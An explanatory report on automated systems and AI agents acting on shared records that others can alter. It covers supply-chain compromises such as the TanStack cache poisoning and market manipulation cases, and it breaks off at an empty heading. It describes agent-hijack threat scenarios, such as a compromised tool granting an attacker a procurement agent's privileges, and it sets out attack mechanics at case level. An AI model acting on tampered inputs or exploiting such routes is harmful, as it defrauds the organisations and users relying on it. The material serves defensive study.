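# Automated systems that trust shared records others can alter: failures and verification in multi-agent AI

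## What does it mean to trust shared state?

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out, for instance by sending an email, editing a file or placing an order. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries describe such systems as running without continuous human intervention, with access to tools, outside data and their own memory.

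Agents often work with other programs and pass much of that work through shared state. Shared state is any record that more than one program reads or writes, such as a file, a database, a cache, a ledger, a price feed or an agent's memory. The program that adds an entry is the writer, and the program that acts on it is the reader. A reader is an automated counterparty if it belongs to the other side of an interaction and acts on the entry before any person has checked it. A program trusts an entry when it acts on the entry without checking it.

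The harm a bad entry can do depends partly on where it is stored. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) sort the state of multi-agent systems into three scopes: a single agent's private state, the orchestrator's records of the plan, and external state such as code repositories, databases and web services. The orchestrator, which is the software that hands out tasks, can log and reverse changes to its own records. Changes to external state are harder to reverse because outsiders may see and act on them before anyone notices a conflict, and undoing them may then take a second, compensating action.

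### One order file, five questions

A hypothetical company buys water pumps, and three of its programs share an order file. A purchasing agent creates an entry for each order with the quantity, the price and the supplier's bank account. A warehouse agent monitors the scanners at the loading dock and sets a status field when goods arrive. A payment program, which is a plain script with no model in it, checks the file every ten minutes and pays the supplier for each order whose status field reads "delivered". The company also gives the supplier's agent access to the file so that it can enter expected shipping dates.

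The payment program is the automated counterparty. Nobody reviews an order between its change of status and the transfer of, say, €18,000 for forty pumps. Whether that transfer is right depends on the answers to five questions about the entry. In each case below, the program skips one question and checks the other four as far as a program can, finding no problem.

1. *Has the entry changed since its writer made it?* (Integrity.) The purchasing agent entered the correct bank account, and someone later altered two digits. The pumps are on the shelf, the right programs made the entries, and the money goes to a stranger.
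2. *Who wrote it?* (Provenance.) The supplier's agent sets the status to "delivered". The payment program has a rule that the warehouse agent may settle deliveries, and that rule is sound, but the program never establishes that the warehouse agent made this entry. The carrier's tracking page shows that a lorry arrived, so nothing looks odd. The lorry held ten pumps.
3. *Was that writer allowed to decide this?* (Authority.) The purchasing agent receives an email from the supplier announcing the delivery and helpfully updates the status itself. The payment program correctly identifies the purchasing agent as the writer and pays. But only the warehouse may accept goods, because only the warehouse counts them, and the company has now paid before anyone did.
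4. *Is it true?* (Truth.) The warehouse agent matches a delivery note to the wrong order. The entry is intact and comes from the writer whose job it is to make it. There are no pumps.
5. *Is it still current?* (Freshness.) The pumps arrived on Monday. On Tuesday the warehouse found them cracked, sent them back and changed the status to "returned". The payment program is working from a copy of the file that it made on Monday night.

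The five overlap somewhat. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference work for people who write internet standards, points out that nobody can verify the origin of data that someone has altered in transit, so verifying who wrote the data also verifies that it has not changed. The overlap does not extend to truth. Shirey defines data integrity as data values staying constant, and treats it as separate from whether the information is correct and whether its source deserves trust.

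Truth is also the hardest property for the payment program to check, because the program cannot observe the loading dock. If it could, most of the other checks would be unnecessary, although it would still have to check authority, since somebody must be entitled to accept the goods. Programs check integrity, provenance, authority and freshness largely as substitutes for a fact they cannot observe, and a record can pass all four checks and still be false.

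### What a hash and a signature can answer

A hash is a short value of fixed length that a public procedure, called a hash function, computes from data of any length. The purchasing agent hashes the fixed part of the order (quantity, price, bank account) and stores the result where the other programs cannot write. Before paying, the payment program hashes the same part of the order with the same function and compares the results. If two digits of the account number have changed, the hashes will not match.

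This works because of two properties that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out. It must be computationally infeasible to find data that produces a hash value chosen beforehand, or to find two different pieces of data that produce the same value. Simpler checksums lack these properties and protect only against accidental changes. Shirey's example of a weak checksum is a single parity bit, which detects a change to an odd number of bits but misses a change to an even number.

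A hash can show only whether an entry has changed, and only if the stored hash is out of reach of anyone who can alter the entry. If the hash sits beside the entry in the order file, whoever alters the account number can compute a new hash and replace the old one. A hash also doesn't prevent changes. The altered entry remains in the file, and a failed check only lets the payment program avoid using it. Log designers extend the same idea with hash chains and Merkle trees, which link many entries so that a change to any one of them can be detected.

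A digital signature adds the writer. For the warehouse agent's "delivered", the steps are these:

1. The warehouse agent holds a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret, and the payment program has the public key.
2. The warehouse agent hashes the entry and combines the result with its private key. The outcome is the signature, which it stores with the entry.
3. The payment program hashes the entry afresh and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.
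4. If the test fails, either the entry has changed or some other key produced the signature. The program does not pay.

Anyone with the public key can run the test, but only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes it. A valid signature is therefore enough to settle two of the five questions, integrity and provenance, provided that the private key has stayed secret and the payment program has good grounds for linking the public key to the warehouse agent. Those grounds are usually a certificate in which a trusted party vouches for the link. Without them, as NIST points out, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim it came from the President of the United States.

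A valid signature alone doesn't show that a record is current, authorized or true. Shirey notes that data with a verified origin may date from any time in the past. If the warehouse agent signs only the word "delivered", without an order number and a time, someone can copy the signed word from last month's order into this month's, and the signature will still pass. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, concluded from experiments with four cooperating agents that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They add that a system that checks only signatures gives its full privileges to whoever holds the key. A false statement can also carry a valid signature, which proves only who made the statement.

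The mathematics behind signatures may also weaken. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer, and according to its *Digital Signatures* page, the US government approved three post-quantum standards in August 2024. In the week of 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind two of the newer designs, including the signature scheme ML-DSA. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic sees no practical break and that US agencies find no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography now in use, though they want industry to upgrade quickly. Part of the agencies' concern comes from unpublished discoveries affecting current cryptography, which AI developers disclosed privately, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to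 Post-Quantum Cryptography*. This is a reason to make the order file's signature algorithm easy to replace, though it does not yet justify doubting a signature that passes.

### The confused deputy

The supplier's agent cannot move the company's money itself, but it can write one word in a file that causes the payment program to move it. Computer scientists call this pattern the confused deputy: a less privileged program or user prompts a more privileged program to misuse its privileges.

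The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article about an event some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code) in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own file in the system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm.

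Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none works. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but users had good reasons to ask for that. It could refuse to write in the system directory, but some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the licence granted by the staff, but no way to specify which it was using for a given write. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff granted the licence, which made it wrong even though nobody had changed it.

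Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user would hand over a capability for the output file, the compiler would hold another for the statistics, and the mix-up could not arise, because a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over. (Hardy worked for a firm that built an operating system on this principle, so the article's remarks on how small and fast such systems turned out deserve some caution. The diagnosis does not depend on them.)

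The payment program is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the company's permission to pay, and it acts on a field that several parties can write to. The Australian guide describes a similar scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. Since every action runs under the trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate. The agencies present this as an illustration, not as a reported incident.

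### Why programs skip the checks

Speed is part of the reason someone would build a payment program that reads one word and pays. Mraz and colleagues measured how much coordination slows a coding job in which several agents removed an outdated feature from a large codebase. When the agents worked in parallel and the orchestrator enforced only the order of tasks, the job took about 40% less time than it did one task at a time, but agents acted on outdated assumptions about the code and overwrote one another's work. The planner then received the failed plan, identified the dependencies it had missed and drew up a better one. That plan succeeded and still ran 1.23 times as fast as the one-at-a-time version. Checking therefore used up a good part of the time saved, but not all of it. These figures are averages over five runs of one task, and the exact numbers may not carry over to other work.

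The effort of checking permissions is harder to measure, because much of it falls on the people who maintain the rules. By Hardy's account, each new permission at Tymshare made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke some legitimate program. The conditions for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. This effort gives teams a reason to check only once. In the Australian guide's procurement scenario, the organisation grants broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Elsewhere, the agencies warn that if a system evaluates permissions only at start-up, an attacker can use a stale "allow" decision.

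Another assumption is that everything inside the system is friendly, which is often reasonable at first. Suppose the pump company wrote its payment program when only two warehouse clerks could edit the order file, so "delivered" meant that a clerk had counted the pumps. Years later the company gave the supplier's agent access to handle shipping dates, but nobody re-examined the payment program, which had always worked. The company had repeated Tymshare's mistake with the licence. The same thing can happen between agents. In the procurement scenario, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs over time and "implicitly trust its actions", though nobody decided that they should.

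### Tampered, mistaken and misleading entries

An entry can be bad in three ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

A tampered entry is one that someone has deliberately altered or forged without permission, such as the bank account number with two new digits. In the TanStack compromise, software build systems accepted tampered files. Hashes and signatures work best against tampering, provided the attacker does not have the key.

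A mistaken entry is one that is wrong without anyone intending it. If a disk fault corrupts a digit, a hash will reveal the change as readily as it reveals an attack, but it won't reveal other kinds of mistake. Mraz and colleagues describe two coding agents that both edit a shared test file. The merged version keeps one agent's edits in place of the other's, and the tests still pass because they now run against the wrong set-up. Both agents had permission to write, and neither violated its instructions. Language models can also introduce errors by inventing information. The Australian guide includes a scenario in which agents under strain produce hallucinated (invented) outputs, and agents further along accept them as true. If the warehouse agent invents a delivery and signs the entry, the signature is still valid.

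A misleading entry is authentic but still leads the reader to the wrong action. Suppose the supplier sends forty sealed crates with the right labels and scrap metal inside. The dock scanners register forty crates, and the warehouse agent, whose job is to record deliveries, writes "delivered". The supplier didn't need to tamper with the file because it could control what the agent measures. The entry may even be accurate, if the warehouse uses "delivered" for crates that have come through the gate while whoever wrote the payment program took it to mean pumps that someone has inspected. To catch this, the company has to open a crate, or at least hear from someone who has.

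## How did software build systems come to accept tampered files?

Developers write only part of the software they release. Much of the rest comes from packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish for reuse. A build system downloads these packages, combines them with the project's own code, runs tests and often publishes the result, usually with nobody watching. It therefore both reads and writes shared state, acting on files that other programs have left for it and producing files that thousands of other machines will use.

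### Registries, caches and version labels

A package registry is a public database of packages. JavaScript developers mostly use npm, and Python developers use PyPI. A maintainer, someone with the right to release a project, uploads a new version, and installer programs download it, often within minutes. Packages depend on other packages, so one command can install code from dozens of projects the developer has never heard of, and some of that code may run during installation. A careful developer keeps a lock file, which lists an exact version and a hash for every package. The installer then rejects any package whose contents have changed since the developer locked it, but it accepts a version that was already malicious when it was locked, because the hash still matches.

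Many projects build their software on GitHub, a website where developers store code and propose changes to it. Its build system, GitHub Actions, runs automated jobs called workflows. Downloading the same packages for every run would be slow, so workflows keep copies in a build cache. One run saves a folder under a name called the key, and a later run that requests the same key gets the folder back. Projects commonly make the key from a hash of the lock file, which lists the packages, so that a change to the list leads to a fresh download. The key still matches if the folder contains the wrong files, because the hash doesn't cover the folder's contents.

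Workflows also use ready-made steps, called actions, from other projects, and usually specify the version by a label such as "v45". In Git, which stores the code's history, this label is a tag that points to one saved snapshot of the code. Anyone with sufficient write access to the project can move the tag to a different snapshot, and workflows that use the tag will then get the new code. Each snapshot also has an identifier that Git computes by hashing its contents, which nobody can move to a different snapshot. A workflow that specifies this identifier gets the same code every time.

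In all three, writer and reader may be strangers to each other, and the reader's usual test is whether a name matches.

### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages, two of each. The fullest account is TanStack's *Postmortem*, which maintainer Tanner Linsley dated the same day. All times below are in UTC.

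The project had a workflow that measured how much a proposed change would add to the size of its packages. Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change, known as a pull request, from their own copy of the code. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before testing a newcomer's code. The size workflow used a different trigger, which skips that approval and treats the run as coming from the project's main branch. The workflow then fetched the outsider's code and built it, which meant running some of it.

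At about 10:49 an attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build". The main test workflow waited for an approval that never came, but the size workflow started at once. At 11:11 the attacker added malicious code to the pull request, and the size workflow built it. At 11:29 the job saved a 1.1-gigabyte folder to the project's build cache, under the key that the release workflow would request next. Two minutes later the attacker reset the pull request, leaving no changed files for a maintainer to see, and closed it, but the cache entry remained.

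Nearly eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, harmless change, which started the release workflow. The workflow requested the key, received the attacker's folder and unpacked it, in TanStack's words, "entirely as designed". Code from the folder ran during the build. The tests failed, so the workflow correctly skipped its publishing step. But the workflow also had permission to obtain a short-lived token that npm uses to identify TanStack's releases, and the malicious code took the token and uploaded packages to npm directly. The first batch arrived at 19:20:39, eight seconds before the run ended with the status "failure".

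A second accepted change had meanwhile started another run, which restored the same folder. That run published the second batch at 19:26:14 and ended in "failure" six seconds later. The attacker never stole a maintainer's npm credentials or edited the release workflow.

An outside researcher reported the malicious releases at about 19:50, with a technical analysis and a list of 14 of the 42 packages. The post-mortem gives the delay as about 20 minutes, but by its own timeline it was closer to 30 from the first malicious release. *TanStack npm Packages Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) reported that StepSecurity, a company that monitors new packages, also flagged the releases that day, with at least five packages in the initial count. The maintainers scanned all 295 TanStack packages and had the full count by about 21:00. By 21:30 they had identified the cache as the way in and emptied it. Withdrawing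 the packages took longer because npm does not let a project remove a version that other packages depend on. TanStack could only mark most of them as unsafe and wait for npm's staff, which left them available to install for hours longer.

The malicious code collected passwords and access keys from each machine that installed it. It also looked up which other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. The attack spread this way to more than 170 packages, including ones from Mistral AI and the automation company UiPath, according to SLSA, a project that defines security levels for software builds. The monitoring company Grafana Labs was a downstream victim and suffered a ransom incident. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production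 systems.

The number of machines that installed a bad version is unknown, and TanStack lists the download figure among its open questions. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) advises treating every machine that installed a bad version on 11 May as compromised.

### The checks that were missing

The size workflow's author had recognized the danger and, in a comment, marked the job that builds outside code as untrusted, with read-only permissions. Those permissions applied to the repository, but GitHub Actions saved cache entries with a separate internal credential that they did not restrict. An outsider who could not write to the project's cache therefore got a workflow to do it, much as Hardy's user got the compiler to overwrite the billing file.

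When the release workflow read a cache entry, it checked only the key. It probably could not have checked who wrote the entry. According to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), neither GitHub's web pages nor its programming interface showed that an entry came from a job handling untrusted input.

The npm registry verified that the token was genuine and came from the right project and workflow. The malicious packages also carried valid attestations, because the attacker's code was running inside the real build. The registry did not check whether the upload came from the workflow's publishing step, and no person reviewed individual releases. TanStack notes that under this arrangement any code in the workflow can obtain a token that allows publishing.

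GitHub recorded two release runs as failed, but npm recorded 84 new releases from those runs. Each record looked normal on its own, and no program compared them to find the contradiction. TanStack had no monitoring of its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. SLSA estimates that an alert on any release from a failed run would have caught the attack within minutes. The alert would have worked partly by luck, because the malicious code happened to break the tests. TanStack concedes that a more careful attacker could have published unnoticed for hours longer. In that case, both runs might have succeeded and triggered no alert.

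One step in this account is less certain than the rest, because the post-mortem lists as an open question whether the size workflow invoked GitHub's caching step. Someone still had to confirm this from the logs. The advisory and SLSA's analysis both present the same account as settled, but SLSA names the post-mortem and the advisory as its primary sources, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The repairs are at least consistent with the account. TanStack disabled its caches, stopped using the risky trigger and tied every third-party action to a fixed identifier, as heise's *After cyberattacks* describes.

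GitHub's documentation had warned about running outside code under this trigger since 2021, and a researcher, Adnan Khan, described the cache attack in 2024. Attackers had already used the same combination against Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, and two versions of that software reached PyPI with a hidden cryptocurrency miner. GitHub changed the defaults only after the TanStack attack. On 18 June GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard code-fetching action that refuses the common unsafe uses. Eight days later, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows that outsiders can trigger in the context of the main branch may still read the shared cache but can no longer write to it. GitHub acknowledges that caching gets worse for a small set of workflows. That is a small drawback compared with the benefit of separating the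 people who may write an entry from the people who rely on it, and it's somewhat puzzling that the change took until 2026.

### SolarWinds: a signed update

SolarWinds is a US company whose Orion software monitors the networks of large organisations. In 2020, intruders whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service had access to the company's build system. They replaced a source file with an altered version while Orion was being built, so the code in the developers' repository stayed clean. SolarWinds signed the finished update as usual, so it had a valid signature when customers began downloading it in March 2020.

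The intruders altered the file before SolarWinds signed it, so the signature that customers could check was genuine. The attack ran until December 2020, when the security company FireEye discovered it while investigating a breach of its own network. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the bad update. The attackers followed up on far fewer of them; in February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

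The SolarWinds intruders altered what went into a build, and the TanStack attacker altered a cache that a build took its tools from. In both cases, customers' machines received a release from the expected source.

### tj-actions: a label that someone moved

The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a proposed change touches. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*, on 14 March 2025 an attacker moved its version tags, from v1 through v45.0.7, to point to a single malicious snapshot. Workflows that requested the same version as before then got different code, even though their projects had not updated anything.

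The new code printed the workflow's secrets, such as passwords and access keys, into the build log, which anyone could read if the project was public. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), from the US government's cyber security agency, CISA, lists GitHub access tokens, npm tokens and private encryption keys among the exposed secrets. The attack began at about 16:00 UTC, and StepSecurity noticed it when its monitoring tool detected a build contacting an unexpected internet address. By 23:00 the company was reporting that most versions were compromised, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised*.

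According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), 23,000 repositories used the action. This figure is usually cited as the damage, but it is an upper bound on how many repositories leaked secrets. A repository leaked secrets only if a workflow ran during those two days, and outsiders could read them only if its logs were public.

The missing check would have been easy to add. A workflow that named the snapshot's identifier instead of the tag would have kept running the old code. The clean-up relied on the same weakness as the attack, since somebody simply moved the tags back. According to the advisory, people who used the tags only needed to replace any secrets that had leaked.

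### LiteLLM: a package without matching source code

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from AI applications to whichever company's language model they use. Many agent frameworks include it for this reason. On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, a malicious version appeared on PyPI, and a second followed soon after. Both stole credentials from the machines that installed them.

LiteLLM's build ran another package, Trivy, which scans software for security problems, without fixing which version it used. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's own account, explains that a compromised Trivy ran in an environment shared with every other step of the build, where the attackers obtained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Developers tend to give security scanners wide access, which makes a compromised scanner a particular problem. The account is provisional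 ("our present understanding"), and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also raises the possibility that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account.

The attackers seem to have used the credentials to bypass the release process and upload straight to PyPI. The malicious code was never in LiteLLM's main source code. PyPI accepted the upload because the credential was valid, and installers accepted the package because it was the newest version of LiteLLM. No one compared the package with the source code it supposedly came from. LiteLLM later compared its previous twenty PyPI releases with their source code, and all of them matched.

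LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before the first user report. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute, so 40 minutes of normal traffic would be fewer than 70,000 installs across all versions. The malicious versions alone had more than 119,000 downloads. Over two and a half hours, that is a little under half of normal traffic. PyPI infers that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs take whatever version is latest.

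Those installers were at risk, but anyone who had not upgraded that day was safe, as were users of the company's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software with fixed versions inside. The mistake in the pump company's order file came from an out-of-date copy. With packages, the newest entry is the one the fewest people have examined, so PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown" of, for example, three days before installing anything new. GitHub has made a three-day wait the default in its tool for automatic version updates, except for security fixes, where the old version is the dangerous one. Three days would have been long enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM and TanStack releases, but the wait would not have helped against the SolarWinds attack.

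| Case | Shared state | What the reader checked | What it did not check | Time to detection | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Signed software update | The company's signature | Whether the update matched the developers' source code | About nine months | Fewer than 18,000 customers installed it; about 100 companies and nine US agencies suffered further intrusion |
| tj-actions, March 2025 | Version label | The label's name | Whether the label still pointed to the same code | At most about seven hours | More than 23,000 repositories used the action; fewer leaked secrets |
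| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Registry entry | PyPI: a valid credential. Installers: name and version | Whether the package matched the public source code | 1 hour 19 minutes to the first report | More than 119,000 downloads |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Build cache, then registry entries | Release workflow: the cache key. npm: a token from the right workflow | Who wrote the cache entry; whether the publishing step had run | About 30 minutes after the first bad release, and over eight hours after the bad cache entry | 84 versions of 42 packages, then a spread to more than 170 packages; downloads unknown |

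### Mechanism and frequency

Reports like these are good evidence of how an attack works. TanStack's timeline is based on timestamps that GitHub and npm recorded separately, and it shows when each program accepted something it shouldn't have. Other projects can check their own workflows for the same weakness without knowing whether such attacks are common.

It is unclear how common these attacks are, and even the size of a single attack can be uncertain. By ordinary measures of traffic, the ChainDrop worm of August 2026 was larger than anything in the table. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than 1,300 on the same day. Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*,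 traced what appears to be the same event to a single compromised GitHub account. The two billion installs in Muncaster's title are the packages' normal monthly traffic, and the number of infected machines may be a tiny fraction of that.

Case reports also cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and these tend to be conspicuous. StepSecurity caught the tj-actions attack because a build contacted an unexpected address. Less conspicuous attacks can last for years. A campaign called MALFEX began placing malicious packages on npm in August 2023. Its eight packages had 40,000 downloads by the time *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reported on the campaign in October 2026. Some of the eight were missing from public security advisory databases, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026),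 so a count based on those databases would be too low.

The closest thing to a survey is a study by researchers at the data company Databricks of about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*, only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, but these accounted for more than 99% of the recorded download exposure. This is a good reason to worry more about takeovers like TanStack's than about fakes, which are far more numerous. The study doesn't show how likely a given install or cache entry is to be bad, because that would also require counting the good ones and finding the bad ones nobody has noticed yet.

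## What happened when trading systems relied on manipulated prices?

The attackers in the software cases had to gain unauthorized access, but anyone with a trading account can place an order. Each order changes a record that trading programs read within a fraction of a second, so a trader can mislead those programs without breaking into anything. The courts then have to decide whether this was fraud or just clever trading.

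### Order books, price feeds and price oracles

An exchange keeps an order book for each thing it trades. The book lists the open offers to buy and to sell, each with a price and a quantity. If the best buyer offers $10.00 for a share and the best seller wants $10.02, no trade happens until somebody accepts the other side's price. The exchange's software then records the trade. "Market price" usually means the price of the latest trade. Trading programs also read the quantities waiting on each side, because a large quantity of buy orders suggests that the price is about to rise. In a book with few open orders, which traders call thin, even a modest purchase can use up the cheapest offers and push the price up a long way.

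A price feed continuously streams these prices to subscribers. Some firms also subscribe to news in a form that programs can read.

A blockchain is a ledger kept in matching copies on many computers, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it. A smart contract can read only what is already on its own chain, so it gets outside prices from a price oracle, a service that collects them and writes them to the chain. Anyone who can change the prices the oracle collects can change the price the contract uses.

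### Automatic liquidation

A lending program on a blockchain usually has no way to identify its borrowers or take them to court, so it asks for collateral worth more than the loan. Suppose a borrower deposits 1,000 tokens, which the oracle prices at $1 each, and borrows $700. To leave room for a fall in price, the program counts only part of the collateral, say 80%. It then tracks the loan with a ratio called the health factor:

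health factor = (number of tokens × oracle price × 0.8) ÷ debt

The loan's ratio starts at 800 ÷ 700, or about 1.14. If the price drops below $0.875, the ratio falls below 1, and anyone may repay the debt in exchange for collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. Programs compete for the discount, so liquidation often happens within seconds, and nobody at the lender approves it. Exchanges that let customers trade with borrowed money apply similar rules but sell the collateral themselves.

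A price that is too low or too high can do harm. If the oracle reports $0.65 while the tokens sell for $0.99 elsewhere, the borrower loses the collateral on a sound loan. If it reports $10, the borrower can take out up to $8,000 against tokens worth $1,000 and never repay it, and the people who supplied the money bear the loss. Liquidations can also cause more liquidations, because selling the collateral lowers its price and pushes other loans below 1.

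### The false Associated Press tweet

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency to falsely announce two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. US share indexes fell by about 1% within minutes. Reuters estimated that this wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, KQED reported. The agency's own market story said the Dow Jones index fell by more than 150 points (Associated Press, 2013), while other reports put the fall as low as 125. Oil prices and the yield on US government bonds also dipped. The agency published a correction at 1:12 p.m., and shares quickly recovered.

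It is less clear how much of the fall was caused by programs. Zarroli (2013), in *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets To Drop*, interviewed Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading, who thought high-speed trading programs were almost certainly why prices fell so fast. That is plausible, but it is one trader's inference, and it doesn't distinguish programs that read the tweet from programs that only followed falling prices. The latter were reacting to genuine sell orders.

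Readers of the tweet took the agency's real, verified account as proof that the agency had written the message. Waiting for a second source would have exposed the hoax within five minutes, but a firm that waits five minutes after a real attack sells at a much worse price than its competitors. The Trade's *Don’t make a hash of it!* said the episode forced an examination of how news should enter automated strategies.

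Nobody has argued that this was permitted trading. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* announced hacking charges against three Syrian nationals. Their group, the Syrian Electronic Army, spread propaganda for the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad. According to KSL's *2 Syrian nationals indicted in pro-Assad hacking scheme*, one pleaded guilty in 2016 to a limited role. The other two were still at large when a grand jury indicted them in 2018.

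### Spoofing: real orders that nobody meant to fill

A spoofer places orders with the intent to cancel them. While the orders stand, they make supply or demand look larger than it is. Other programs adjust their prices, and the spoofer trades at the better price. The US Congress banned spoofing by name in 2010.

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person to face a criminal trial under the ban. For about ten weeks in 2011, his software placed small orders that he wanted filled and much larger ones on the opposite side of the book, which it cancelled almost at once. This earned about $1.4 million. A jury convicted him in 2015, and the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the verdict in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). The court cited records from one exchange, where about 36% of the small orders were filled but only 0.08% of the large ones.

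Coscia's lawyers reasonably argued that his large orders were real, because anyone fast enough could have accepted them and he would then have had to honour the trade. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders. The court ruled that the crime is placing an order while intending to cancel it. It also held that commodities fraud requires a scheme to deceive but not a false statement, a point that came up again in the Mango Markets case.

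Each large order falsely suggested that the trader wanted to trade. The other programs didn't check for this, and it is hard to see how they could have. The orders were unaltered and current, and the trader was entitled to place them. Public order books don't show who placed an order, so only the exchange and the regulators could see that the same trader kept cancelling orders.

### Mango Markets, October 2022

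Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg built up a large position there in contracts whose value followed MNGO, the platform's own token. He then bought MNGO heavily on other trading platforms. Mango's oracle took its price from such platforms, so the price Mango used rose sharply and his position showed an enormous profit. Mango's program accepted that profit as collateral and let him withdraw about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies, most of it other customers' money. When he stopped buying, the price collapsed, and so did the value of the collateral.

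The oracle had reported prices at which people had actually traded, but the program wrongly treated those prices as what the collateral would fetch if somebody had to sell it. A cap on loans against a thinly traded token would have limited the damage, and averaging the price over a longer period would have made the scheme more expensive.

In *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, White describes an attacker who forged an oracle's price update, so that a lending program valued a small deposit at billions of dollars. The program failed to establish the price's provenance, meaning who had written it. This differs from the Mango case, where the provenance was sound.

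At trial in April 2024, the defence called Eisenberg's conduct a "successful, legal trading strategy" and argued that Mango had allowed every trade, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. Prosecutors said, "The more he pumped, the more he could steal". The jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025) reports that the judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out all three convictions on 23 May 2025.

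The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because the trial took place in the wrong district. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the government hadn't tied his conduct closely enough to New York, as Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains. Prosecutors could therefore consider trying those charges again, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). Only the wire fraud ruling concerns programs. The judge acquitted Eisenberg outright on that charge because the evidence did not show a false statement to Mango.

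Lawyers and reporters describe this second reason differently. WeirFoulds, a Canadian law firm, takes it to mean that Eisenberg could not have made false representations to an automated contract at all. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, he was acquitted partly because he had used a flaw in Mango's design and the service had no terms against doing so. If WeirFoulds is right, a trader could hardly ever commit this kind of fraud against a program, whereas on DL News' account a platform could protect itself by writing down what it forbids. DL News' account seems closer to the ruling, since Bloomberg and Venable both describe a failure of proof at this particular trial.

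WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge did not accept Mango's design as an excuse for Eisenberg's trades on other platforms, where he had allegedly manipulated the price of MNGO. The argument that the code allowed his trades applies, at best, to those he made on Mango.

Prosecutors appealed the acquittal in 2026. They argue that the judge "ignored critical evidence" on the wire fraud charge, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The acquittal is therefore not yet a settled precedent.

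### The Peraire-Bueno case, April 2023

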